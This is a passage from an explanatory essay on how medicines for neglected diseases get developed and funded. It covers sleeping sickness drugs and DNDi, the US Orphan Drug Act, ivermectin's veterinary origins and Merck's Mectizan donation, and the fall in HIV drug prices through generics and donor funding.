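In 2000 US regulators approved eflornithine again, this time as Vaniqa, a cream that slows the growth of facial hair. Bristol-Myers Squibb sold it at $54 a tube. An MSF supporter noticed the ingredient in a New York pharmacy. The American television programme *60 Minutes* showed sleeping sickness patients dying untreated or enduring melarsoprol, then showed the advertisement for the cream.

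In May 2001 the manufacturer, by then called Aventis, signed an agreement with WHO. The company promised enough eflornithine, melarsoprol and pentamidine (the standard first-stage drug) to meet global need for five years. It also promised money for treatment and research programmes, and technical help for any firm willing to take over production in the long term. Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for part of the first year's eflornithine.

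The cosmetic cream was probably not the only reason patients could get the drug, although Cathy Hewison, a doctor at MSF's clinic in the Sudanese village of Ibba, believed it was the only reason her hospital had it. Patients needed a sterile drug for infusion, and selling a cream gave nobody a commercial reason to make one. Bayer had also announced in 2000 that it would resume production of two other sleeping sickness drugs, and the Aventis agreement covered melarsoprol and pentamidine. None of these had a new cosmetic use, so campaigners could evidently get drugs back into production without one.

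Still, years of talks had not produced a new supply of eflornithine before the cream appeared. The contrast between a beauty product and a withheld cure made the story easy to tell on television, and the cream brought in a second company with a reputation to protect. Most likely, the negotiators set the terms, publicity hurried the companies into accepting them, and the cream mattered mainly because it caused the publicity. The three came so close together that nobody can measure their separate effects.

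The companies gave up little. MSF's *Supply of sleeping sickness drugs confirmed* values the Aventis donation at about $5 million a year, while experts thought a full control programme would cost $40 million a year. Eperon and colleagues report that Sanofi, Aventis's successor, later subtracted the value of the donated drugs from a $5 million annual grant to WHO, so WHO had less cash for control programmes when more patients received eflornithine.

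The free drug did not reach everyone. Each patient needed 56 two-hour infusions, four a day for 14 days, and many clinics could not afford the sterile water, tubing and nursing. In 2008, seven years after the agreement, 51% of second-stage *gambiense* patients in Africa were still receiving melarsoprol. Aventis's gift had solved the problem of production, but the rest of the treatment still depended on clinics' purchasing power.

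### How a product development partnership works

The 2001 agreement secured the supply of old drugs, but no company had a commercial reason to invent a better one. Donors funded that work through product development partnerships, non-profits that develop medicines with companies and public laboratories. About a dozen exist, most founded around 2000. MSF, the Institut Pasteur, Indian and Kenyan public research bodies and others founded one of them, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), in Geneva in 2003.

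A partnership of this kind starts from patients' needs, which researchers turn into a "target product profile", a specification for the drug they want. In the profile for sleeping sickness, which Eperon and colleagues reproduce, the ideal drug is a once-daily tablet that works in both stages of the disease and is taken for less than a week. It would cure more than 95% of patients and kill fewer than one in a thousand. The partnership then looks for promising compounds, pays laboratories and hospitals to test them, and drops the ones that fail.

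Donors bear most of the cash cost. By the end of 2025 they had committed €921 million to DNDi, according to DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026). The British government had pledged the most, €205 million, followed by the Gates Foundation with €142 million and MSF with €99 million. This is push funding, although DNDi pays many of its suppliers only when they reach agreed milestones.

Companies contribute compounds, expertise, manufacturing and the work of registering a drug. DNDi discovered acoziborole, its newest treatment, with two smaller companies, Anacor and Scynexis, and developed it with Sanofi. Sanofi's cash payments are modest. It paid about €450,000 in 2025 for work on registration and supply, and its commitments since DNDi began total €5.9 million. These figures understate Sanofi's contribution, because DNDi records donated goods and staff time separately and does not try to value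 all of them.

Companies and partnerships set the rights to each drug by contract. Typically, the company keeps the commercial rights it values in rich markets, and the partnership secures affordable supply for poor patients. A partnership can also negotiate a share of any reward. When US regulators approved fexinidazole, DNDi's earlier pill for sleeping sickness, they awarded a priority review voucher, which can be sold and entitles its holder to faster review of another drug. DNDi's contractual share was worth €39 million, more than it spent on all its research and access work in 2025.

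### From 56 infusions to one dose

The first improvement combined two old drugs. Nifurtimox, a pill for Chagas disease, worked poorly against sleeping sickness by itself, but adding it to eflornithine cut the number of infusions from 56 to 14. In a randomised trial in the two Congos, the combination was no less effective than eflornithine alone, and 14% of patients had severe side effects, compared with 29% on eflornithine alone. WHO added the combination to its list of essential medicines in 2009, and by 2013 more than 95% of reported second-stage patients received it. Treatment still required a hospital, and a kit for four patients weighed 39 kilograms.

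Fexinidazole replaced the infusions with ten days of pills, but WHO's guidelines still required patients to stay in hospital. Doctors also had to judge how far the disease had advanced, sometimes by drawing fluid from the spine with a needle (a lumbar puncture).

Acoziborole is taken as a single dose of three tablets. Betu Kumeso, Kalonji and colleagues gave it to 208 patients aged 15 or older at ten hospitals in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Guinea, and followed them for 18 months (*Efficacy and safety of acoziborole in patients with human African trypanosomiasis*, 2023). The treatment succeeded in 159 of the 167 late-stage patients (95.2%) and in all 41 patients at earlier stages. The researchers counted every death and patient lost to follow-up as a failure. The late-stage success rate was 98.1% when they left out five patients whose outcome could not be judged fairly. Four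 patients died during the study, and the researchers attributed none of the deaths to the drug.

The trial had no control group because the disease had become so rare that patients were hard to recruit, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had advised a single-arm design. The disease is nearly always fatal if untreated, so 95% survival free of the parasite is convincing evidence that acoziborole works. It is weaker evidence that acoziborole works as well as the combination therapy, because the researchers had to compare their patients with those in earlier trials, where 94% had been treated successfully. A trial of 208 people is also too small to reveal rare side effects, so researchers began a larger one, with 900 people on acoziborole and 300 on a placebo. The participants' blood tests suggested infection, but doctors had found no parasite in them.

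In February 2026 EMA gave a positive opinion on acoziborole for use outside the European Union, which makes it easier for African countries to register the drug. EMA's *New single-dose oral treatment for human African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness)* limits the recommendation to patients aged 12 or older who weigh at least 40 kilograms. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered it in June. Acoziborole is not yet approved for the faster-acting East African form of the disease. Cal, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness* that eliminating the disease will require extending the drug to that form.

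By the time acoziborole arrived, the epidemic had largely subsided. Reported cases fell by 72% between 2000 and 2011, from an implied 25,000 or so to fewer than 7,000. Cases of the *gambiense* form then fell from 2,110 in 2016 to 565 in 2020, and remain below 1,000 a year. Eperon and colleagues caution that the true number may be up to three times the reported one. Most of the fall came before doctors had either of the new pills. WHO, national programmes and charities achieved it by testing whole villages, treating the infected and controlling the flies. Safer treatment presumably helped, since people have more reason to get tested if the treatment is unlikely to kill them. Acoziborole's main value is in eliminating the remaining cases, because health workers can test and treat patients in remote villages without a hospital.

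### Who supplies the money

The research group Impact Global Health surveys spending on neglected-disease research every year in a project called G-FINDER. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the total for 2023 at $4.17 billion. Its list of neglected diseases includes HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but it counts HIV products only if they are aimed at poorer countries. The money came from the following sources:

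| Source | Spending in 2023 ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 1,968 | 47% |
| Other governments and international bodies | 654 | 16% |
| Gates Foundation | 775 | 19% |
| Other philanthropies | 154 | 4% |
| Drug companies | 619 | 15% |
| Total | 4,170 | 100% |

Two funders therefore supplied two-thirds of the money. Spending fell for the third year in a row in 2024, by nearly $97 million, according to *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026), a policy paper from the global health non-profit PATH.

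Cabral and colleagues put drug research spending by US companies alone at nearly $100 billion a year, about 24 times what all funders worldwide spent on neglected diseases. The $619 million that companies worldwide spent on these diseases is about 0.6% of the US figure. About $1.07 billion of the money that Impact Global Health could assign to a stage of research went to clinical trials and follow-up studies for all the neglected diseases combined, which is within the Congressional Budget Office's range for the cost of developing one new commercial drug.

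The partnerships received roughly $300 million in 2023, about 7% of the total. Their income had fallen for five consecutive years and was down more than 60% from its 2008 peak. Anderson (2026) reports in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* that the Gates Foundation, which provided almost half of what remained, cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024. Britain increased its support by 55% that year but is reducing its whole aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027.

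DNDi cut its spending on research and access by 23% in 2025, from €48.8 million to €37.8 million. Spending on sleeping sickness fell by 36%, on leishmaniasis by 32% and on Chagas disease by 27%. Some of the sleeping sickness cut may reflect the completion of work on acoziborole. Other cuts came from donors. The Gates Foundation, for example, reduced one grant for river blindness and related worm diseases from $8.2 million to $2 million. DNDi lists the departure of donors first among its main risks and says their priorities are moving towards health security and away from neglected diseases. Its spending on dengue, which is spreading as the climate warms, rose by more than a third.

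At the World Health Summit in Berlin in late 2026, Veronika von Messling, a director-general at Germany's research ministry, called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal". But she told them that funders could no longer keep an unspoken promise that every good partnership would be funded. Her ministry gave the partnerships $4 million in 2023 and is not among their largest backers, but Germany plans further cuts to global health spending in 2027.

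The American share of the funding is the most exposed to a single country's politics. US government funding fell by 6% in 2023, and the National Institutes of Health cut its contribution for the fourth year running. Proposals for much deeper cuts to global health followed, but Congress largely rejected them in its interim bills for 2026, according to the *2025 Impact Report* from GHTC, a coalition that had lobbied against the cuts.

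### The case against push funding

A funder who pays for research in advance has to choose which disease, laboratory and molecule to back. Applicants usually know more than the funder about a project's prospects, and they have good reason to sound hopeful. A company spending its own money will abandon a project it no longer believes in, but a team that lives on grants may lose its income if it does so. Partnerships reduce this problem by managing many projects and moving money between them, but donors still have to judge the partnerships.

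Funders have left wide gaps. In 2023, 80% of the research funding that Impact Global Health could assign to particular diseases went to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. These diseases kill many people, so a large share is defensible, but research on trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing, and research on yaws, a disfiguring skin and bone infection, received almost nothing. Self-interest also affects where the money goes. Devex reports that about 90% of the $71 billion that rich countries spent on global health research between 2007 and 2023 went to institutions in their own countries. Those institutions may often have been the best qualified, but governments also find it easier to defend grants to local universities than to laboratories abroad.

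Funders also pay for research that fails. HIV vaccine research received $671 million in 2023, more than half of the HIV research funding in the survey, although decades of work had produced no approved vaccine. Industry halved its spending on HIV vaccines that year after a candidate failed in two trials, while the Gates Foundation increased its support. If funders had only promised to buy a successful vaccine, they would have avoided these losses, but companies might not have made the attempts, and a vaccine that prevented HIV could be worth many failed ones.

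Acoziborole shows what push funding can do. None of the 11 funders that Betu Kumeso and colleagues list for the trial was a drug company. DNDi spent €5.3 million on sleeping sickness in 2025, more than €5,000 for each reported case, and no plausible price per dose would repay that. A donor could offer a large prize for the finished drug, but universities and public hospitals can rarely wait ten years to be paid.

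The cost has been low by commercial standards. Donors have committed €921 million to DNDi since 2003, for all its diseases, which is about the low end of the official range for what companies spend on one new drug. The comparison somewhat overstates DNDi's advantage, because DNDi's total leaves out much of what companies contribute in kind, several of its treatments reuse old molecules, and the commercial figure includes the cost of tying up capital for years. Even so, donors evidently did not need to match industry's budgets to obtain a cure.

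They have not provided a lasting source of money. Revenue from a profitable drug can pay for the next one, but DNDi has to persuade its donors again every few years, and success can make that harder. Impact Global Health found that funding for vaccines against pneumonia and meningitis fell by more than 85% in the decade to 2023, after companies launched effective ones. A similar loss of interest in sleeping sickness would be dangerous, because the disease came back in the 1970s after the money for controlling it ran out.

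## Drugs for rare diseases and for farm animals

Around 2001, some 300,000 suspected cases of sleeping sickness were not enough to keep an already developed drug in production. Yet companies develop drugs for diseases that few Americans have, and for cattle, which have no money. These two examples help separate the effect of money from that of the number in need.

### What the Orphan Drug Act grants

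Until the 1980s, companies neglected rare diseases even in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved only about two drugs a year for them. Congress responded with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which now covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country. A company can apply for "orphan designation" while its drug is still in development, and designation brings several benefits:

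- For seven years after approval, the FDA will not approve another company's version of the drug for the same disease, even if no patent protects it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act* describes exceptions, for example when the first company cannot make enough.
- A tax credit covers 25% of the cost of clinical trials. It covered 50% until Congress halved it in 2017.
- The FDA waives the fee it normally charges for reviewing a drug, offers research grants and advises companies on trial design.

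The credit, grants and waiver reduce the fixed cost of development, while exclusivity lets the company charge a higher margin.

The FDA had approved 38 drugs for rare diseases when the Orphan Drug Act passed and later approved another 599, according to BioSpace's *Orphan Drug Act Boosted Rare Disease Therapies, But Access is Uneven*. In 2025 the agency's main drug centre approved 46 new drugs, and FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 23 of them as having orphan designation.

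The Act does not account for the whole increase. Geneticists worked out the causes of many rare diseases in the same period, and before 1983 companies had no reason to seek an orphan label. The totals also include new uses for old products. Law360's *Orphan Drug Approval Takeaways From Recent FDA Data* (2022) reports that many drugs had been on the market for at least six years when they received their first orphan approval.

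Some orphan drugs cost $100,000 to more than $500,000 per patient per year, according to PolicyRisk, a website about public policy.

### Cystic fibrosis and river blindness

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs with thick mucus. River blindness comes from a worm that blackflies carry. The worm's larvae spread through the skin, causing severe itching, and can cause blindness if they reach the eyes. Krücken, Holden-Dye and colleagues (2021), in *Development of emodepside as a possible adulticidal treatment for human onchocerciasis*, put the number of people infected at about 21 million.

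| | Cystic fibrosis | River blindness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Fewer than 200,000 in the United States | About 21 million, nearly all in sub-Saharan Africa |
| Price | Some orphan drugs cost $100,000 to $500,000 a year or more | The maker of the main drug asked $3, then $1, then gave it away |
| New drugs since 1983 | Eight orphan approvals by 2022 | Two, both first developed for animals |

At $100,000 a year, the bottom of the range for expensive orphan drugs, 630 patients would spend as much as 21 million people paying $3 each.

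The Act offers the same benefits for some diseases of the poor. Malaria drugs, for example, can qualify because malaria is rare in the United States. By the end of 2022, the FDA had granted 28 orphan designations for malaria and 108 for cystic fibrosis, although malaria has far more patients worldwide. Like a patent, exclusivity mostly helps companies earn more from patients or insurers who can already pay. The gap in approved drugs was much smaller, with six for malaria and eight for cystic fibrosis, probably because malaria is among the diseases that donors fund most generously.

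Even in a country as rich as the United States, only about 5% of the roughly 7,000 known rare diseases have an approved treatment, according to the National Organization for Rare Disorders' *Orphan Drugs in the United States*, and cancers account for 38% of orphan drug approvals. Some of the remaining diseases have too few patients for a company to recover its costs even at a very high price, and others are scientifically difficult. Counting diseases rather than patients can make Americans with rare conditions look worse off than the poor, because a disease with 50 patients counts as much as one with 21 million.

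### Common diseases with rare subtypes

A company can also qualify by defining a disease narrowly. Lung cancer is common, but only some lung tumours carry a particular mutation. Two of the drugs that received orphan status and approval in 2025 treat lung tumours defined this way. Ibtrozi is for those with a change in the ROS1 gene, and Hyrnuo is for those with certain mutations in the HER2 gene.

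The approvals alone don't prove that companies divide common diseases into smaller ones to collect benefits that Congress meant for rare diseases, as critics say. A drug that blocks one faulty protein helps only patients whose tumours produce it, so doctors would need to divide lung cancer this way even if the Act did not exist. FDA also lists Hernexeos, another new drug for lung cancer with HER2 mutations, which did not have orphan designation. At least one company was evidently willing to develop such a drug without that status.

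Orphan approvals for old drugs raise similar doubts. The company has already paid for most of the drug's development, so the benefits of orphan status may reward it for work it would have done anyway. But somebody still has to test the drug against the rare disease, and the patients may have no other treatment.

The 50% share of new approvals overstates how much effort goes to patients with diseases that are rare in the ordinary sense. The comparison between cystic fibrosis and river blindness avoids this problem because cystic fibrosis is a distinct disease rather than a subdivision of a common one.

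### A subsidy that patients won

One objection to using rare diseases as evidence about markets is that the Orphan Drug Act is a public subsidy. Before the Act passed in 1983, private companies neglected these patients even though they lived in a rich country. Today, few patients could pay $100,000 a year themselves, so insurers and public programmes pay most of the bill.

They obtained this help through politics. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from California, sponsored the Act. Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, calls Abbey Meyers, founder of the National Organization for Rare Disorders, the "prime mover" behind it. Few people have any given rare disease, but 25 to 30 million Americans, nearly a tenth of the population, have one. By campaigning together, they gained an influence over public money that they could not have had as buyers in separate markets.

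Public bodies have sometimes taken charge of developing drugs rather than only subsidizing them. Health officials in California led the development of a treatment for infant botulism, a form of poisoning by bacteria in the gut that affects only about 100 American children a year.

The rare-disease case therefore shows political as well as private purchasing power. A small group is much easier to help when the government and insurers around it are rich, but this doesn't mean that companies left to themselves will serve anyone who lives in a rich country. Political help can also be cut. Republicans in Congress first proposed abolishing the tax credit or restricting it to one use per drug, then settled on halving it.

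### A medicine for livestock

Ivermectin, the main drug for river blindness, came out of a search for animal medicines. In 1973 the Kitasato Institute in Tokyo and the American drug company Merck began looking for useful compounds that microbes produce. Ōmura, the chemist who led the Japanese side, recalled in his Nobel lecture, *A Splendid Gift from the Earth* (2015), that their first targets included antibiotics to make livestock grow faster.

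The institute sent Merck selected microbes, and Merck's scientists tested the broth from each culture on mice with intestinal worms. One of the first 50 microbes produced a broth that killed all the worms with little or no harm to the mice. Merck's chemists modified the broth's active ingredient to make ivermectin, which went on sale for animals in 1981. Ōmura says that drugs in this family became the world's best-selling veterinary products within two years and brought in about $1 billion a year for a quarter of a century.

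River blindness affected 20 to 40 million people in the 1970s, but no company wanted to develop a drug for it because, in Ōmura's words, "there was no apparent commercial market". An international control programme in West Africa sprayed insecticide from aircraft to kill blackfly larvae in rivers. Public money also supported a search for drugs, in which scientists screened well over 10,000 compounds.

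The crucial clue was Merck's finding, by 1978, that ivermectin worked against a horse worm related to the one that causes river blindness. William Campbell, who led the research, told Merck's managers that a drug of this type might prevent the blindness. In 1981 Mohammed Aziz, a Merck doctor, tried ivermectin on a small group of patients, and a single dose substantially reduced the larvae in their skin for at least six months. Merck and WHO then ran larger trials together, and French regulators approved a human version, Mectizan, in 1987.

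### The search for a buyer

Sales to farmers had made ivermectin worth discovering, so Merck did not have to recover the full cost from patients. Even so, Merck could not find anyone to pay for the human version.

*The Mectizan (Ivermectin) Donation Program for Riverblindness as a Paradigm*, a World Bank staff paper by Coyne and Berk, reports that Merck first proposed a price of $3 for ivermectin, in line with other antiparasitic drugs, but the patients could not afford it. Merck then approached the US government and international organisations, and eventually offered to cut the price to $1, but still found no buyer. Four years earlier, Congress had agreed to subsidise drugs for Americans with rare diseases.

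This failure is unusually clear evidence about purchasing power, because Merck already had a safe and effective drug. Merck would not have needed donors if patients or their governments could have paid, although each possible donor may also have hoped that another would pay. The sums were small for a rich country. Coyne and Berk calculate that supplying the African programmes at $1 a tablet would have cost $55 million in 2000, about a twentieth of the annual sales to animal owners.

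In October 1987 Merck announced that it would give Mectizan to everyone who needed it for river blindness, for as long as they needed it. The Kitasato Institute gave up its royalties. Merck's search for a buyer suggests that it hoped for some revenue, though some accounts present the human trials as charity from the start.

Coyne and Berk report that Merck gave little thought to the donation's cost before deciding. Merck's culture and reputation both weighed against the alternative, which was to abandon a drug that could prevent blindness and that many people already knew about. The donation later won the company awards and improved employees' morale. US tax deductions substantially reduced its net cost, so American taxpayers paid for part of a drug that their government had declined to buy.

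Before the donation began, people worried that it would discourage research on tropical diseases because companies would expect to be asked to give drugs away instead of selling them. Coyne and Berk saw no sign of this, but companies were already doing little research on these diseases.

### What the donation achieved

Merck donated about 170,000 Mectizan treatments in 1988 and 385 million in 2023, according to the Mectizan Donation Program's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026). By the end of 2025, Merck had shipped 14.7 billion tablets, enough for 5.24 billion treatments. In 1998 it extended the donation to lymphatic filariasis, another worm disease, which causes painful swelling of the legs and genitals. The drug company GSK donates albendazole, which patients take with Mectizan.

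Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Niger have eliminated the transmission of river blindness. Niger became the first African country on the list in January 2025, after combining mass treatment with control of the flies that spread the disease. Across 14 countries, 53.4 million people no longer need treatment for it.

It is harder to say how much suffering the drug itself has prevented. Ōmura credits the programme that covered 19 African countries from 1995 with preventing the loss of 17.4 million years of healthy life. In *The case of ivermectin*, which presents Merck's view, Sturchio said in 2001 that the wider effort had prevented more than 600,000 cases of blindness. But spraying had begun in West Africa 13 years before the donation and probably prevented some of those cases. Coyne and Berk suspect that adding ivermectin to the spraying there brought only a moderate return on its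 full cost. In the later 19-country programme, most of the benefit came from the drug.

The donation would have achieved little without people to distribute the tablets. Sturchio recalls that governments at first doubted whether they could deliver even a free drug. But patients take Mectizan only once or twice a year, and the tablets don't need refrigeration, so trained villagers can hand them out. This made the gift far more useful than free eflornithine, which required 56 infusions for each sleeping sickness patient.

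Merck was still offering the tablets free in 2025, but somebody had to pay for training, transport and supervision. The United States cut $114.5 million from its programme for neglected tropical diseases that year (Mectizan Donation Program, 2025), and the number of treatments approved fell by 14%. Angola and Mozambique suspended their applications for lack of money, and Ghana, Tanzania and Togo gave one round of treatment for river blindness instead of two. Part of the fall was due to timing, because approvals for Guinea and Nigeria were moved into 2026.

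### Other drugs that began in animals

Ivermectin is one of many human drugs that began as animal medicines. Albendazole and mebendazole, which people now take in hundreds of millions of doses a year against intestinal worms, did too. Bayer and E. Merck, a German company separate from the American Merck, first patented praziquantel as a veterinary drug. It is now essential against schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic flatworms. Krücken and colleagues note that almost all the drugs for worms that people catch from soil entered the veterinary market first. Moxidectin, the second new drug for river blindness, was also a veterinary drug first.

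This spillover depends on whether a parasite in poor people resembles one in animals whose owners can pay for drugs. Ivermectin does nothing against protozoa, the single-celled parasites that cause malaria and sleeping sickness.

Even when an animal drug works in people, it may not be the drug they most need. Public researchers had wanted a river blindness drug that killed the adult worms. Ivermectin kills only the larvae, so whole communities have to keep taking it for up to 15 years, until the adults die. It can also cause life-threatening reactions in people heavily infected with a different African worm, *Loa loa*.

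The next candidate is emodepside, a worming treatment for cats and dogs that may kill or sterilise the adult worms. Bayer and DNDi agreed in 2014 to develop it for people, and by 2021 it had passed the first stage of human trials. Donors are paying to adapt a drug that exists because pet owners would buy it.

### Served through another's purse

Farm animals have no money of their own, but they get drugs because their owners can pay for them. Parasites cause large losses in the livestock industry, so farmers were willing to buy ivermectin for their cattle. This is consistent with the claim that markets serve purchasing power, since the buyer of a drug can be someone other than the patient.

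The kind of medicine an animal gets depends partly on what its owner wants from it. *Ivermectin*, a review of the drug's uses, describes two later drugs of the same family. Eprinomectin, for farm animals, protects dairy farmers' income by letting them go on selling milk after treating a cow. Selamectin, for pets, is safer than ivermectin for dogs with a mutation that makes them sensitive to ivermectin, which matters to owners who love their dogs. Few farmers would pay to keep a cow comfortable after it had stopped giving milk, however much the cow might benefit.

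People without money can also depend on others having a reason to pay. Farmers bought ivermectin for their livestock, and African patients with river blindness benefited only because the same drug happened to work on them. Merck then helped these patients deliberately, out of a mixture of compassion and concern for its reputation. Americans with rare diseases are in a stronger position because they can vote, and many have contracts that oblige their insurers to pay.

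A benefactor's goodwill can last for decades, but it does not give a company the same incentive to improve a product as paying customers do. In the 1980s Merck released new formulations of ivermectin for livestock and pets almost every year. For the donation programme, it changed the tablet from 6 to 3 milligrams to make it easier to use in the field. The next new drug for river blindness came 31 years after Mectizan.

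## HIV: what poor patients gain when rich patients share the disease

Ivermectin helped people with river blindness because their worm happened to resemble one in horses. People with HIV in poor countries had the same virus that was killing people in New York and Paris. The spillover reply to the argument from neglected diseases is that the poor gain a great deal from research aimed at the rich, and HIV is therefore the best case for it.

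Once rich patients have paid for a drug's development, factories can make it for little more than the cost of ingredients and labour. Where patents have expired or never applied, other manufacturers can copy the drug, and competition pushes its price down towards that cost. Poor patients then benefit from a billion-dollar invention without having to pay for its development or rely on charity.

Poor patients gain from sharing a disease with rich patients only if both need the same product, somebody is free to copy it, and poor buyers can pay at least what it costs to make. Patients must also live long enough to benefit, and untreated HIV usually kills within about ten years of infection.

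### From $10,400 a year to less than $45

In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with three drugs at once. The virus mutates so quickly that it soon becomes resistant to a single drug, but it rarely becomes resistant to three taken together. AIDS deaths in those countries fell sharply within a couple of years. Most people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where the average income was well under $1,000 a year and almost nobody could afford the treatment.

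In February 2001 the Indian generics maker Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year to MSF and $600 to governments, compared with about $10,400 in the United States. Cipla later put the three drugs into a single pill and, around the end of 2003, halved its price to $140, according to Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India*. MSF's target of $200, set in July 2000, had looked ambitious at the time.

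| Date | Treatment | Price per patient per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2001 | Patented drugs in the United States | $10,400 |
| February 2001 | Cipla's offer to governments | $600 |
| February 2001 | Cipla's offer to MSF | $350 |
| Around the end of 2003 | Cipla's three-in-one pill | $140 |
| 2023 | Newer three-in-one pill, bought through the Global Fund | Under $45 |

The newer pill is also a better treatment. It contains dolutegravir, which has milder side effects than the older drugs, and the virus seldom becomes resistant to it.

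### Why the price fell

Cipla had no research costs to recover, but its chairman, Yusuf Hamied, said in a recollection published by MSF that its first offer was "a losing proposition at the time", made on humanitarian grounds. A firm that loses money on every patient cannot supply millions of them, so the low price could last only if larger orders and cheaper production made it profitable.

The offer still put pressure on other drug makers. Cipla soon opened it to the government of any developing country, with no limit on time or quantity, according to MSF's *Progress Reported on Implementation of Offer for More Affordable Anti-AIDS Drug* (2001). MSF (2001) surveyed prices between July 2000 and August 2001 and attributed steep cuts by the patent holders to generic competition and international pressure. By the time Cipla was charging $140, the patented equivalents cost about $700. The discounts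 cost the patent holders little because American patients went on paying far more and the companies had sold very few of these drugs in Africa at the old price. Their incentive to invent new ones came from rich countries.

Cipla could copy the drugs because India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, its deadline under the TRIPS Agreement. Cipla could also combine the drugs in one pill, which improved the product as well as the price. Three different companies held the patents on those drugs and sold them only as separate pills.

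Patents could still keep generics out of the countries that needed them. About 40 drug companies sued South Africa's government over a 1997 law that allowed it to import cheaper medicines, then dropped the case in April 2001 after protests around the world. That November, World Trade Organization members declared at Doha that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. They confirmed that a government may issue a compulsory licence, which lets a manufacturer copy a patented drug without the owner's consent.

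Once India began granting patents on medicines, its manufacturers needed permission to copy newer drugs. Patent owners have often given permission through voluntary licences, which allow generic firms to supply a list of poorer countries for a small royalty or none. The owner of dolutegravir agreed to such licences in 2014, a year after US regulators approved the drug. Threats of competition and bad publicity probably encouraged these agreements, but companies also lose little by licensing a drug in countries where they would sell very little of it.

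Pooled buying lowered prices further. A generic manufacturer has fixed costs too, because it must set up a production line, prove its copy works like the original and register it in each country. Small, irregular orders from dozens of health ministries give it little reason to spend that money. By 2003 a foundation had negotiated the $140 price with Indian manufacturers for several countries, and India's government obtained the same price for its own patients. The Global Fund and the US programme PEPFAR later placed much larger orders.

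Governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002 to pool their donations, and the United States founded PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, a year later. Both funded the response to HIV in poorer countries. By 2007 donor governments were spending $5.0 billion a year on it, according to *Donor Government Funding for HIV in Low- and Middle-Income Countries in 2025*, a report from KFF, an American health-policy organisation.

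If all of that $5 billion had gone on drugs, it would have treated about 480,000 people at the American price of $10,400, or nearly 36 million at $140. Donors therefore needed cheap generics to treat anywhere near as many patients as they did, and the generic manufacturers would have had few customers without donors. Dividing credit for the success between competition and aid makes little sense, because each multiplied the effect of the other.

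### Lives saved, and deaths during the delay

About 32.1 million people now take HIV treatment, 29 million of them in developing countries, according to *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the annual report of UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme. The world's death rate from HIV has fallen by nearly two-thirds since 2003. *Financing Global Health 2025* (2025), by IHME, a research institute at the University of Washington, calls aid "instrumental" in that fall.

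CIDRAP's *Reports detail scope, impact of global HIV funding cuts* repeats the usual estimate that PEPFAR alone has saved more than 26 million lives. Any such estimate comes from comparing the real world with a hypothetical one without the programme. It also credits PEPFAR with saving lives that depended on the drugs' inventors and generic manufacturers too.

Treatment came too late for many others. Dawn reported that three million people died in 2003 for lack of the drugs, which were by then seven years old. Later UN estimates are lower, at roughly two million deaths in 2004, the worst year. If treatment could have saved only half of those two million people, a year's delay at that stage caused about a million deaths.

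Drug prices caused only part of the delay. Many districts had no clinic that could test for HIV or monitor patients, and South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether the virus caused AIDS while his government held back treatment. But waiting for the patents to expire would have taken much longer. The last American patent on the three drugs in Cipla's pill ran until 2012, 16 years after combination therapy began, and most people who already had HIV in 1996 would have died by then.

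### Children with HIV

Rich and poor adults needed the same drugs, but almost all children with HIV lived in poor countries. By the late 1990s, doctors in rich countries could usually stop a pregnant woman from passing the virus to her baby. In Africa, where few women got the drugs that prevent this, hundreds of thousands of babies were still infected every year.

A child's medicine is a separate product with its own fixed cost. Small children cannot swallow adult tablets, their doses change as they grow, and a company has to run new trials to show what dose is safe. One of the main drug combinations for children was a bitter syrup that was more than 40% alcohol and was hard to use in villages without electricity because it needed refrigeration. US regulators approved dolutegravir for adults in 2013 but a version for babies only in 2020.

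DNDi, the partnership behind the new sleeping sickness drugs, lists children's HIV among the diseases it works on, though adult HIV has one of the best-funded markets of any infection. The drug compounds were available for African children, but nobody had a commercial reason to make them in a form a child could take. Poor patients can therefore be neglected even when rich patients have the same disease, if they need the drugs in a different form.

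### Lenacapavir

The newest HIV drug has reached poor countries much faster than combination therapy did. Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead Sciences, is a twice-yearly injection that has prevented nearly all HIV infections in trials. US regulators approved it for prevention in June 2025. Bloomberg's *Gates-Backed Effort to Widen Use of $40 HIV Prevention Shot* (2025) reports an American list price of more than $28,000 a year, about 700 times the $40 that generic manufacturers have announced for poorer countries. American insurers often negotiate discounts, so the real ratio is smaller.

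In 2024, Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to supply 120 low- and middle-income countries. This made possible two agreements between donors and Indian manufacturers in September 2025 (O'Neill Institute, 2025). In one, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the health agency Unitaid and the South African research institute Wits RHI partnered with Dr. Reddy's. In the other, the Gates Foundation gave Hetero upfront money and a guaranteed sales volume. The upfront money is push funding and the guarantee is pull funding, although here both support the manufacture of a drug that already exists.

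The $40 price is similar to that of existing daily preventive pills, according to the Access to Medicine Foundation, so a health ministry could switch people to the injection without a larger drug budget. The foundation expected generics within three years of publication of the final trial results, compared with six years or more for similar medicines in the past. The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) reports that the first generic doses reached Zambia in November 2026. The Fund expected a delivery to Uganda within days and one to Zimbabwe in early 2027.

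Gilead sells its own version to the Global Fund and the US government at no profit, so African countries did not have to wait for generics. The first doses arrived in Eswatini and Zambia in 2025. Gilead's chief executive, Daniel O'Day, said in a statement carried by the University of Liverpool that this was the first time a new HIV medicine had reached sub-Saharan Africa in the year of its US approval.

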